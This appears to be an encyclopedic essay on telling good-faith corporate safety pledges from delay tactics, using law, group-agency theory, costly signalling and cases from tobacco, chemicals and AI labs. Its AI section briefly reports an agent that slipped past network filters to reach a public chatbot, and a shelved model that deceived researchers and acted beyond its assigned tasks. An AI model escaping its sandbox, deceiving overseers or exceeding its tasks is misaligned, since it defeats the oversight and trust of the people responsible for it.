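# Tests for telling good-faith safety commitments from delay tactics

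## What a safety pledge is, and what good faith and delay mean

A safety pledge is a public promise by a firm or an industry, not required by law, to study, limit or stop a hazard. Firms tend to make such promises when scientists report that a profitable product or process may be harming people, the evidence is incomplete, and a regulator, a court or a large body of customers has begun to take an interest. The firm promises to pay for research, hold itself to a standard, or halt if the danger turns out to be real, and it keeps selling in the meantime. Some of these promises have led to real restraint, while others have done little except let the firm keep selling for years. On the day of the announcement, readers can judge the promise only by its wording and the firm's record.

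Companies in tobacco, chemicals, nuclear power and artificial intelligence have all made pledges of this sort. In 1954 the six major American cigarette manufacturers set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to pay for the studies of smoking and health that the industry promised in a newspaper advertisement, the Frank Statement. In the mid-1970s DuPont, the largest producer of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in spray cans and refrigerators, promised to stop making them if credible evidence showed a threat to health. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and agreed to let its inspectors hold their plants to a common standard. Since 2023 several frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous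 capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them.

These pledges were all voluntary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) sets out the ordinary view that a person is free not to make a promise, but once they make one, they owe it to the particular people who received it to keep it. A safety pledge fits this view a little awkwardly, because the firm addresses everybody at once and the people most at risk may never have heard of the pledge.

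### Good faith and the insincere promise

A firm acts in good faith when it makes a pledge it intends to carry out, and acts on that intention for as long as the pledge stands. Because the definition covers conduct as well as initial intention, a firm can make a pledge in good faith and later stop acting in good faith.

Judges have dealt with the state-of-mind part for well over a century because people sue over it. In an English case of 1885, Lord Bowen held that a man's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", which means that he can misreport it. Ayres and Klass (2004) build on that remark in *Promissory Fraud Without Breach*. They concede that breaking a promise and lying are different wrongs, but a person who promises usually does two things: she takes on an obligation, and she tells her listener that she now intends to do the act. If she has no such intention,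 she has already misled him, whether or not she later does the act.

Law professors Ian Ayres and Gregory Klass wrote a book about promises made without the intent to keep them, *Insincere Promises* (2005). Their *New Rules for Promissory Fraud* turned the book into draft rules for courts. Under these rules, whether a promisor misrepresented her intention depends only on the facts at the time of the promise. A firm that meant to run a safety study when it promised one, but dropped it three years later, did not misrepresent its intention. If the firm never meant to run the study, its promise was insincere even if it later ran the study because new managers took over.

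Under the rules, a promise represents an intention to perform unless the setting shows otherwise, for example through an open disclaimer or a custom of the trade. A firm accused of bad faith could argue that readers take voluntary industry pledges as expressions of hope, so it never claimed to intend anything. Ayres and Klass would allow this argument but hold that, whatever the custom, anyone who promises represents at least that she is not planning to break the promise. Plenty of firms probably lack an intention to perform without intending not to perform. For example, a board might sign an industry pledge because everyone else is signing, with no plan either to honour it or to break it.

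Safety pledges are rarely contracts, but that also doesn't matter much. Ayres and Klass argue that a promisor who never meant to perform should be liable for fraud in many cases, though not all, where no court would enforce the promise. They add that leaving people free of contract is easier to accept when the most egregious promisors can still be sued.

Ayres and Klass argue that a promisor's intent matters to the listener because it helps predict what the promisor will do. They would have courts read a bare promise as representing at least a 50 per cent chance of performance, and adjust that figure to the context. A habitual opium smoker who says he intends to quit, for example, gives weaker grounds for confidence than a dutiful roommate who says he intends to do the dishes. Bagchi (2008), in *The Accidental Promise*, is wary of this focus on probability. Bagchi argues that subjective intent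 has its own place in the practice of promising, which is why even Ayres and Klass keep it as an essential part of the crime of false promise, and that their reforms would radically change existing law. Bagchi's emphasis on intent seems right for someone deciding how harshly to blame a firm. But a regulator deciding whether to shelve a rule because of a pledge needs to know the probability of performance, since even a perfectly sincere firm should not reassure the regulator if it has only a one-in-five chance of delivering.

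Philosophers of language had given a similar account. Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, groups pledges with promises, vows and threats as acts in which the speaker expresses an intention, whether or not they have it. He calls the expressed state of mind the act's sincerity condition. This explains why it sounds wrong to say "I promise to do it but I do not intend to". Austin (1962), in *How To Do Things with Words*, had argued that a promise given in bad faith is still a promise. The hero of Euripides' *Hippolytus* pleads that his tongue swore but his heart did not, and Austin rejects the plea because it would also excuse the bigamist and the man who refuses to pay his bets. By the same reasoning, a firm that pledges only for show has still made a pledge, and the public may hold the firm to it.

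Austin declined to call an insincere promise a lie. Marsili does call it one in *Lying by promising* (2016), and found that ordinary speakers' judgements fitted his definition in the cases he tested. Under that definition, a promise is insincere if the speaker does not intend to do the act or believes that he will not do it. For example, a firm may promise to sell a safe substitute by a certain date and want to do so, while its managers accept their engineers' view that it cannot. On Marsili's account, that promise is insincere because the firm does not expect to keep it.

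### Four ways a pledge can fail

Breaking a safety pledge does not by itself show that a firm never meant to keep it, though people usually conclude that it does. Under the draft rules of Ayres and Klass, non-performance is evidence of the promisor's original intention but is never conclusive, since she may have changed her mind. At least four different sequences of events can end with a pledge on record and the hazard still in place.

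The firm may have been insincere from the start. Ayres and Klass mention Penelope, who promised her suitors an answer when she finished weaving a funeral cloth, but undid each day's work every evening. The suitors could see her weaving. Likewise, a firm can run a laboratory, spend a budget and print an annual report while planning never to reach a conclusion.

Other firms mean what they promise but abandon it later, when new owners arrive, the cost doubles or a competitor gains ground. Ayres and Klass accept that a promisor may privately intend to perform unless some misfortune makes it too costly, so long as she has no special reason to expect that misfortune and it is not especially relevant to the deal. They are less forgiving if she privately intends to back out for something better, such as another person's offer. By their standard, a firm that pledges restraint while its own forecasts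 show restraint becoming unaffordable next year is hiding a condition it should disclose. How a firm abandons a pledge also matters. Withdrawing it publicly gives regulators and customers a chance to respond, but a firm that disbands the team and leaves the pledge on its website is no longer acting in good faith, even if it was sincere at first.

A sincere pledge can also fail through bad execution. Suppose a firm promises to find out whether its product causes a rare disease that normally strikes one worker in 10,000 each year, and the product in fact triples that rate. The firm pays for a study of 500 workers over five years. In those 2,500 worker-years, the researchers should expect 0.75 cases. They have about a 47 per cent chance (e to the power of −0.75) of seeing none, and even one case could prove very little. A firm might order this study through an honest statistical mistake or to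 avoid finding harm, which makes its motive hard for an outsider to judge.

Finally, a firm may keep every term of its pledge without reducing the hazard. Ayres and Klass give a similar example from property law, using an invented case. Leona signs an option contract with Donald, agreeing that within a year she will either buy his land for $100,000 or pay him $5,000. She doesn't intend to buy. She is building a shopping mall next door and wants to keep the land from a competitor until she has a year's head start. When the year ends, she pays the $5,000. Donald has still lost something, because he priced the option low, believing she might well buy. Ayres and Klass think he should recover damages, although Leona has broken no promise. A firm that promises only to fund research can use the same tactic, paying for the research while a regulator who expects useful results delays acting.

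A pledge can shift between good faith and delay. For example, managers may start a research programme in earnest and notice some years later that keeping the question permanently under study helps them put off acting on it.

### Delay as an effect and as an aim

A delay tactic is a pledge whose main effect for the firm is to postpone regulation, liability or loss of customers while the hazard continues. In everyday speech, the term more often means a promise made in order to gain time, but a pledge can meet this definition even if nobody intended the delay.

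Two clinics report liver damage among workers who use a degreaser made by a firm called Calder. The labour ministry drafts a limit that would cut the workers' exposure by three-quarters. Calder's managers honestly doubt the reports and want to know the truth. They fund a five-year study at a university, leave the design and publication to the university, and promise to withdraw the degreaser if the study confirms the damage. The ministry reasonably puts its draft aside until the results are in. The study runs a year late and confirms the damage, and Calder withdraws the product within a month.

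Judged by its effect, Calder's pledge was a delay tactic, even though the company kept every word of it and nobody schemed. For six years, 3,000 workers breathed the solvent at full strength while Calder collected revenue. The draft limit would have spared them the equivalent of 13,500 worker-years of full exposure.

Suppose a rival firm offers the ministry an identical study because its lawyers have advised the board that a pending study will stall the limit. The ministry issues the limit three months later anyway. The firm intended delay from the start but caused none.

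So a single pledge can show both good faith and delay. Some readers will find it unfair to accuse Calder of a delay tactic, because if the clinics had been wrong, the limit would have burdened a safe product and waiting for better evidence would have looked sensible. That is a fair defence of Calder's managers. It is a weaker defence of the ministry, which treated the study and the limit as alternatives when it could have had both.

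Accusations against real firms usually combine claims about effect and aim. In *Blowing Smoke*, from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, the center's director, physician Alan Blum, traces a strategy of "endless research, not action" to a committee that cigarette manufacturers created in 1954. The committee became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964 and lasted until state attorneys general forced the industry to shut it down in the late 1990s. This part of the charge concerns effect. Blum's claim about aim is that the committee offered lucrative work to scientists willing to cast doubt on the evidence against cigarettes. An observer in 1960 could have counted the years that had passed without restraint by the industry, but could only have guessed at the purpose behind the hiring.

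### Whether a firm can intend anything

Calling a firm sincere or insincere assumes that a firm can have an intention. But a corporation has no mind in the ordinary sense, and its scientists, lawyers and executives may believe quite different things about the hazard and the pledge.

The American philosopher Peter French argued in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979) that corporations have intentions of their own. Every corporation has what he called an internal decision structure, consisting of a chart of offices and ranks, and rules by which people recognise a decision as the company's. When individual managers' choices pass through this structure properly, they become the corporation's own act, done for the corporation's reasons, whatever private reasons each manager had. On this view, a pledge that the board adopts by the usual procedure expresses a corporate intention.

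French's account runs into difficulty when a company doesn't follow its official structure for making decisions. If only acts that follow that structure belong to the corporation, then a company whose charter forbids illegal acts could never break the law, which is absurd. If the corporation's acts are instead those that follow its actual, informal way of deciding, then an outsider learns rather little from the formal adoption of a pledge, because a board can unanimously approve a research programme and a finance committee can then underfund it.

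Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) starts from a voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma. A firm might promise to halt production if the evidence shows harm and its own product is the cause. This is a conditional commitment, a promise of the form "if X is found, we will do Y". The firm's three directors meet to decide whether the promise requires it to halt.

| | Does the evidence show harm? | Is the firm's product the cause? | Must the firm halt? |
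|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. A board that wants to be consistent must use some procedure other than a majority vote on every question, such as voting on the conditions and accepting whatever they imply. It may then hold a position that most of its members reject. List and Pettit take this as a reason to treat a well-organised group as an agent with attitudes of its own.

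Not everyone accepts that step. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test of the dilemma and concludes, more modestly, that people hold individuals and majority-voting bodies to different standards of rationality. It takes the theory to bear on the design of institutions rather than on whether groups have minds. Even this modest conclusion is useful for safety pledges. If a pledge doesn't state which vote decides, a board of three honest directors can find, by two votes to one on each condition, that every condition for keeping its promise has been met, and then vote two to one to carry on.

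If a firm can have attitudes, we still need to know which ones it has when its people disagree, or when they privately reject what they have agreed to announce. Some philosophers say that a group believes whatever its members openly and jointly accept as the group's view. Jennifer Lackey objects to this in *Group belief* (Oxford University Press), using a slightly fictionalised version of Philip Morris. All the directors believe that smoking is addictive and linked to lung cancer. Because of the money at stake, they jointly adopt the official position that it is neither addictive nor harmful, and they advertise and defend that position. On the joint-acceptance view, the company now believes its denial. Lackey thinks the company is plainly lying, and it is hard to disagree. The same reasoning applies to intentions, so a board does not come to intend something merely by resolving to announce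 it.

Internal disagreement is harder to judge than such a unanimous pretence. Hormio (2022), in *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint*, cites the United States Environmental Protection Agency, whose new administrator declared in 2019 that climate change was not a top environmental crisis, although the agency's scientists had written otherwise for years. The administrator may have believed this, but Hormio argues that a spokesperson's sincere statement can still amount to a lie by the organisation if it contradicts what the organisation knows. To count as honest, a statement by an expert organisation must meet two conditions. It must not conflict with what the organisation, or the relevant part of it, already knows, unless the organisation gives a coherent reason for the change. The organisation must also have formed its position in good faith, including in how it gathered new evidence.

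An executive can sincerely announce a pledge that the firm does not intend to keep. For example, a chief executive who never reads the toxicology reports may sincerely promise that the firm will follow the science, while its toxicologists consider the question settled and its lawyers have asked them not to say so in writing. Ayres and Klass allow for this, since an agent who promises on behalf of a principal can be mistaken about what the principal intends.

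Hormio's account of group belief suggests a workable standard. On this account, a group believes something when a significant proportion of its "operative members", the people with authority to decide in that field, believe it in their roles as members, and the matter falls within the group's concerns. For intention, the relevant people are those who control the money, staff and decisions that the pledge calls for. A firm intends to keep its pledge when enough of them plan, as part of their jobs, to keep it. The chief executive's sincerity matters little if the finance director has set no money aside. The standard will give the wrong answer where somebody who holds no office has the real power, but it lets people judge a firm's intentions by its budgets and who has authority, which outsiders can sometimes see.

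### Testing the terms and the conduct

Outsiders usually see too little to judge what a promisor intended. The only direct evidence of her original intention is her own statements, as Ayres and Klass observe, and these rarely come to light, or do so late. In August 1970 the tobacco defence lawyer David R. Hardy wrote a confidential letter warning about indiscreet comments by the industry's scientists, including references to "biologically active" components. Reason's *Actual Knowledge* opens with that letter, in a review of three books on the industry that appeared in 1996. A health official who wanted to know in 1970 how the manufacturers' lawyers regarded their scientists would have had to wait about 25 years.

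Courts face the same shortage and rely on circumstantial evidence. Ayres and Klass list the usual signs of insincerity: the promisor broke the promise soon after making it, though nothing had changed; did not prepare to perform; knew when she made the promise that she could not or would not perform; deceived people in other ways; or had broken similar promises without excuse. Any sign that she expected to gain by performing counts in her favour. They warn that the same fact can support either conclusion. Partial performance is often good evidence of sincerity, but a promisor may also take a few small steps just to keep the other side waiting and put off a lawsuit.

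An outsider can check several of these things without a subpoena. Public records often show whether the firm has hired anyone, whether it kept its last pledge and whether keeping this one would cost it money. The wording of the pledge can be checked on the first day, before anyone has relied on it. Testing the wording also catches a pledge like Calder's, where an inquiry into motives would find nothing wrong and the workers would go on breathing the solvent. The drawback is that a sincere firm with a carelessly drafted pledge will look worse than it is, though it can at least redraft the pledge.

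Six tests apply to the terms of a pledge and the conduct under it:

- What does the pledge cost, and would an insincere firm find it too expensive to imitate?
- Who does the research, and can the firm choose, direct or dismiss them?
- Who may publish the results, including results that hurt the firm?
- What finding, fixed in advance, would oblige the firm to stop?
- Who checks that the firm is keeping the pledge, and can they see enough to find a breach?
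- What does the firm lose if it breaks the pledge?

The added question concerns interim protection: what does the firm do to reduce the hazard while the research is still running?

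## Costly signals and how much a pledge should change one's mind

Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can enforce it. Such messages can still inform people. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) begins with a game in which one player sees how a coin landed and sends a message to the other, who has to work out the result from it. Both win if the second player gets it right, so the first has no reason to lie and the second can trust the message. But a firm accused of imposing a hazard gains if people believe its promise, whether or not it means to keep it, and a delaying firm can write "we will follow the science" as easily as a sincere one.

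The usual remedy is a costly signal, an act that observers can treat as evidence of sincerity because an insincere firm would find it too expensive to imitate. The economist Michael Spence set out the theory in 1973, using education as the example. In his model, employers cannot see how able an applicant is, and a degree teaches nothing useful but is easier for able students to earn. Getting a degree is therefore worth the effort only for able students, so employers can safely offer graduates higher wages.

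For a safety pledge, let B be what the firm gains if regulators and customers believe it. Let S be the cost of some further act to a sincere firm, and D the cost of the same act to a delaying firm. The act separates the two when

S < B < D

Suppose a company that makes solvents would gain $200 million if the labour ministry believed its safety pledge, because the ministry would then shelve an exposure limit. The ministry asks the company to let a university publish whatever it finds about the solvents. A sincere company would expect agreeing to cost $50 million, mostly from awkward headlines, so it would agree. A company with damning results in its own files would expect a cost of $600 million, more than it stands to gain, so it would refuse.

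If the ministry asks instead for $100 million towards a research institute, both firms pay, and if it asks for $250 million, neither does, because the cheque costs them the same. Delaying firms may also have more to gain from being believed, because they expect regulation to hit them harder. If being believed is worth $150 million to the sincere firm and $400 million to the delaying one, only the delaying firm will pay the $250 million. The size of a research fund is therefore poor evidence of good faith on its own.

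### How far to move

Bayes' rule tells an observer how much to change an estimate. In its odds form it is

odds of sincerity after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the firm is sincere than if it is delaying. Take an observer who starts at even odds. Suppose 95 per cent of sincere firms would make a bare pledge to study the hazard, and 90 per cent of delaying firms would too. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. Odds of 1 to 1 become 1.06 to 1, which is a probability of 51 per cent. Now suppose the observer proposes a demanding term, such as free publication, that 60 per cent of sincere firms and 10 per cent of delaying firms would accept.

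| What the firm does | Sincere firms that do this | Delaying firms that do this | Likelihood ratio | Probability of sincerity, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a bare pledge | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Accepts the demanding term | 60% | 10% | 6 | 86% |
| Refuses the demanding term | 40% | 90% | 0.44 | 31% |

These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has counted how many firms are sincere and how many are delaying. But they show why a pledge alone should barely change anyone's mind. They also show that a refusal is far from proof that a firm is delaying, because nearly a third of the firms that refuse in this example are sincere.

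The result depends heavily on the starting probability. For an industry with a bad record, an observer might begin with a 10 per cent chance that a firm is sincere, or odds of 1 to 9. If the firm then accepts the demanding term, that probability rises only to 40 per cent. A regulator also cares whether the firm delivers. If 70 per cent of sincere firms deliver and 10 per cent of delaying ones do, an 86 per cent chance of sincerity implies a 61 per cent chance of delivery.

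An observer who multiplies the ratios from six related tests that a firm has passed will end up far too sure that it is sincere. Multiplying is correct only if, among firms of the same kind, those that accept one term are no more likely to accept another, but the same lawyers often approve both. Two terms with a ratio of 6 each would give a product of 36 and a probability of 97 per cent. If every firm that accepts the first term also accepts the second, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 86 per cent. In an intermediate case, among firms that have accepted the first term, 90 per cent of the sincere and half of the delaying might accept the second. The second ratio is then 1.8, the product is 10.8, and the probability is about 92 per cent.

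### What a promise to stop costs

The most demanding thing a firm can promise is to halt if research proves harm. Its expected cost is

e × p × L

where e is the chance that somebody enforces the promise, p is the firm's private estimate of the probability that harm will be proved, and L is what it loses by stopping. Let L be 1,000 and the benefit of being believed be 200. With certain enforcement (e = 1), a firm that puts p at 0.05 expects to lose 50, so it signs. A firm that puts p at 0.8 expects to lose 800 and does not. If enforcement has only a one-in-ten chance (e = 0.1), the expected losses fall to 5 and 80, and both firms sign. The worried firm starts to refuse only when e rises above 0.25. Legal penalties are one way to get it there.

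A firm can also lower p without making its product safer. Harm has to be proved, and a firm that picks the researchers can pick ones who are unlikely to prove it. If its product has a 0.8 probability of being dangerous, but the study it commissions has a 0.1 probability of detecting the danger, p is 0.08. The promise then has an expected cost of 80 even if enforcement is certain, so the firm signs.

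The formula separates the two firms by their private beliefs about the hazard, not by their sincerity. A cynical firm whose managers are confident that the product is safe will sign because it expects never to pay, while a sincere firm whose toxicologists are worried will find the same promise very expensive. Weak enforcement makes this worse. At e = 0.1, a delaying firm with p = 0.8 expects to lose 80, but a firm with the same p that regards its word as binding must count the full 800, whether or not the pledge is enforced.

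A promise to stop on proof of harm adds no burden for a sincere firm whose board has already decided to stop in that case. Many boards that haven't decided may still intend to act responsibly when the results come in, but want to control the timing or fear that a court would read the promise more strictly than they meant it.

So a signature is mostly evidence that the firm's managers think proof of harm is unlikely, and a refusal is evidence that they may be worried. A refusal is useful to a regulator whatever the firm's motives. If a solvent maker will not promise to stop, the ministry should raise its estimate of the danger and perhaps bring forward the exposure limit.

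### Four kinds of cost

Firms can make their pledges more credible by taking on different kinds of costs. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) sorts such costs by whether the sender bears them now or later and whether the amount depends on the sender keeping its word. The paper is about states threatening war, but its categories also apply to firms.

A firm sinks a cost when it spends money now that it cannot recover whether or not it keeps its word, as when it builds a laboratory. It ties its hands when it will pay later only if it breaks its word, for example by forfeiting a bond. Instalment costs, such as an annual research budget, fall due later whatever the firm does. The firm pays reducible costs now but recovers them by keeping its word. For example, a chemical company might build a factory for a safe substitute before any law requires the switch. The factory earns back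 its price if the company switches as promised, but stands idle if the company carries on with the old product.

CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, has applied the same scheme to AI. Its examples include public commitments to test models (tied hands), investment in testing facilities (sunk), tools that track the chips used in data centres (instalment) and spending on interpretable models (reducible).

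In December 2017, Quek recruited 1,707 American adults online to test how observers respond to each kind of cost. Participants read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each participant to one of the four mechanisms and to a cost of 0, 2 or 10, on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6.

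| Mechanism | Average credibility at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For sunk costs, tied hands and instalments, a low cost made a signal no more credible than no cost. Average credibility fell slightly, but the drop could be due to chance. A high cost raised credibility clearly for sunk costs and somewhat for tied hands. For instalments, the difference between no cost and a high cost was not statistically significant, which Quek interprets as a discount for future payments. Only reducible costs raised credibility at both levels.

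Quek explains the failure of signals with small costs using an idea from the political scientist James Fearon, that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of resolve. For example, a tobacco company that gives a thousandth of its advertising budget to cancer research may show people how little it cares.

These results show what participants believed, but not whether they were right. More than half of those who read that X had sunk nothing still found its threat credible, so people believe costless threats more than they should. In an earlier experiment by Quek, players with real resolve were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents gave way equally often with or without the signal. The wording also seems to have affected the ratings. A cost of zero means the same thing under all four mechanisms, yet the average ratings at zero ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is wider than the change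 three of the four mechanisms produced when the cost rose from zero to ten. The ranking of the four mechanisms is therefore less certain than the finding that a small cost adds credibility only when the sender can recover it by keeping its word.

### Why honest firms hold back

Threats and reassurances differ in what they cost an honest sender. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that a signal needs to be costly only for a dishonest sender. A government that really will fight can publicly commit to fighting at no cost, because it won't back down and face the consequences. But a peaceful state that cuts its army to prove it is peaceful also makes itself more vulnerable to other states. Most of the reassuring signals that scholars have identified carry this kind of cost, so honest states hesitate to send them and instead send weaker ones, which dishonest states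 can copy.

A safety pledge is a form of reassurance, and keeping it can leave a firm exposed to its rivals, much as military restraint can leave a country exposed to other armies. A manufacturer that withdraws a product alone may lose customers to a competitor that still sells it. Several AI developers have cited competitors when weakening their promises to pause.

Refusing a very expensive term is weak evidence of bad faith. Suppose 20 per cent of sincere firms would accept the term, and 2 per cent of delaying ones. Acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of 10, and raises the probability that a firm is sincere from 50 to 91 per cent. Refusal lowers it only to 45 per cent, because most firms of both kinds refuse. An activist who demands that a firm shut down for a year to prove its sincerity will therefore learn very little from a refusal.

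Signals can also become less informative over time. Yoder observes that a rising state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do once it is strong. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They call Yoder's point the power shift problem and add a second, the type shift: a government's aims may change because its personnel change or because it gains power. A young company that depends on the goodwill of regulators, recruits and investors is in a similar position to the rising state. Its early restraint is weaker evidence of what it will do when it dominates its market under a new chief executive.

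### Faking and gaming

Rosenstock asks how hard it would be for an AI developer to send a given signal without doing what it stands for. An ethics statement is easy to fake, while a promise to submit to independent audits is harder to fake if the audits take place. Signals that are easy to fake require no real change in behaviour, but those that are hard to fake may be incompatible with staying competitive, which is Yoder's problem again.

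Rosenstock also worries about gaming. Once firms know that observers reward a signal, the link between the signal and the behaviour weakens. In the earlier example, 60 per cent of sincere firms and 10 per cent of delaying ones accept a term. After a few years, consultants might have taught delaying firms to accept it without harming themselves, perhaps by agreeing to free publication and then funding only studies too small to find anything. If 40 per cent of delaying firms now accept the same wording, the ratio drops from 6 to 1.5. An observer who began at 50 per cent confidence that a firm was sincere should then rise only to 60 per cent when it accepts.

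Some of the best evidence is therefore conduct that firms never meant as a message. Rosenstock counts every visible act of a company as a possible signal, including by-products of ordinary development. The allocation of computer chips is a good example, because a firm can't appear generous with chips without actually handing them over.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the work 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Less than a year later it disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said that the team never got close to that share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, including spare capacity between the quarterly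 budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. In 2026 Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by the *New Yorker*, put the team's share at around 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

The promise cost OpenAI nothing on the day it was announced. OpenAI had pledged to pay in instalments, but nobody had defined them. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years with the bulk in the fourth. On the last reading, nobody could have shown a breach before 2026. In the formula, e was close to zero.

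An insincere company would have made the same promise to gain recruits and a reputation for seriousness, so the announcement was only slightly better evidence than a bare pledge. It was better because it contained a number, and Kahn would have had no story if OpenAI had promised "substantial resources" instead.

It is harder to say whether the company meant the promise in 2023. Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when the board fired chief executive Sam Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, had voted for the firing and never returned to work, so the team lost the one person with the standing to argue for its chips. On that account, the promise looks sincere, but its sponsor lost power. Another source, however, said the shortage had been there from the start. Never preparing to keep a promise is one of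 the usual signs of insincerity, so the date the shortage began is evidence of whether the company meant it.

The episode should lower confidence in OpenAI's later promises about how it will allocate resources, at least where outsiders can't see how it does so. It is weaker evidence about whether the company would halt a dangerous training run.

### The 2026 pauses and the shelved model

In 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it disclosed that August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

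The second pause followed an accident on 20 September, when an AI agent that was supposed to be training on a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run, then suspended all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was fixed and tested for further holes by attacking the system. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the accident. The wider suspension began after the first run was stopped, so it may have lasted less than 11 days.

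Eleven days is about 3 per cent of a year, which is a real loss in a race between companies that release models every few weeks. But the loss may have been smaller than it looks. Earlier in September, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, described OpenAI as so short of computing power that it had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. OpenAI could have offset part of the loss by using idle training chips to serve customers, though nothing public shows whether it did.

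An insincere company would also have had reasons to pause. Agents that escape onto the internet can embarrass or damage their owner before anyone else. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both heading for stock market listings, and a company about to sell shares wants to look in control. Still, a company interested only in appearances could have fixed the filter and restarted the one affected run. OpenAI stopped much more and published its conditions for starting again. A likelihood ratio of about 2 in favour of good faith seems fair, which would raise a 50 per cent probability to 67 per cent.

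The 11-day halt in September supports only a narrow promise, that OpenAI will stop briefly to repair a fault it knows how to repair. It gives little evidence about whether OpenAI would stop for months over a danger with no known remedy, which would be a much greater sacrifice.

The continuing burdens may turn out to be better evidence than the pause. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that stricter requirements are slowing releases. The Next Web gives the company's estimate that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent of compute, coincidentally the same figure as in the 2023 pledge. This estimate, like the report, comes from OpenAI, and outsiders would need to see the accounts before giving it much weight.

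During the September pause, OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company had confirmed it would not release the model, for safety reasons. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that in tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

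OpenAI gave up any revenue the new model would have earned beyond that of GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched earlier that month. The gap was short, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The commercial motive is also hard to separate from the safety motive. Customers let these models act on their behalf, so even a company with no interest in safety would hesitate to sell one that lies and exceeds its instructions.

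The cancellation is decent evidence that OpenAI's release tests can block a release, which is what a company promises when it says it will not ship a model that fails them. A harder case would be a model that customers loved but that endangered only third parties, for instance by helping a few users build weapons.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had rules against using its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use, Anthropic refused, and it lost the contract. Patell and Guest mention earlier Pentagon awards to Anthropic and three other developers with a ceiling of $200 million, which gives a rough idea of the money involved. Losing the goodwill of a very large customer may have cost Anthropic more.

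This case is the best evidence of the four, because Anthropic kept an existing promise when keeping it became expensive. A delaying firm would readily have published the same limits, then looked for a way around them when the customer objected. Anthropic may have gained something in return, such as the loyalty of staff and of customers who dislike military work. An insincere firm might conceivably have kept the promise for the same benefits, but it would have had to accept a certain loss in the hope of an uncertain gain.

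The refusal makes the promise to keep those two limits more credible, but the limits are narrow. The index's expert reviewers criticised Anthropic for other military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school that killed many civilians. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Keeping one promise also doesn't show that a company will keep the rest. In the same report, the institute lists Anthropic among the developers that have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally.

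## Independence of the researchers

Firms that promise to investigate a hazard usually pay for the investigation, because few others have both the money and a reason to spend it. Their money gives them several ways to influence what researchers find, and a firm can give up some of these while keeping the rest. So it helps to break independence into five narrower questions:

- Who chooses the researchers?
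- Who chooses the questions they study?
- Who controls the renewal of their funds?
- Who holds the data?
- Who can dismiss the director?

A firm that chooses the researchers can get favorable findings without corrupting anyone. Scientists disagree about most hazards in the early years, so the firm can appoint people who already doubt the danger and let them speak freely. The firm can also choose the research questions, which works even when the researchers suspect that the product is harmful. If a solvent maker pays the country's best liver specialists to study hereditary liver disease, they may do excellent work without learning what the solvent does to the liver.

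A firm that funds research can gradually skew the evidence by choosing which grants to renew. Suppose it funds 20 scientists, of whom ten report signs of harm and ten do not. Every three years it renews half of the grants in the first group and 90 per cent of those in the second, and it does not replace the scientists it drops. After three rounds, about one scientist who reports harm remains, along with about seven who do not. The firm has not altered any results, and each refusal could pass for an ordinary budget decision.

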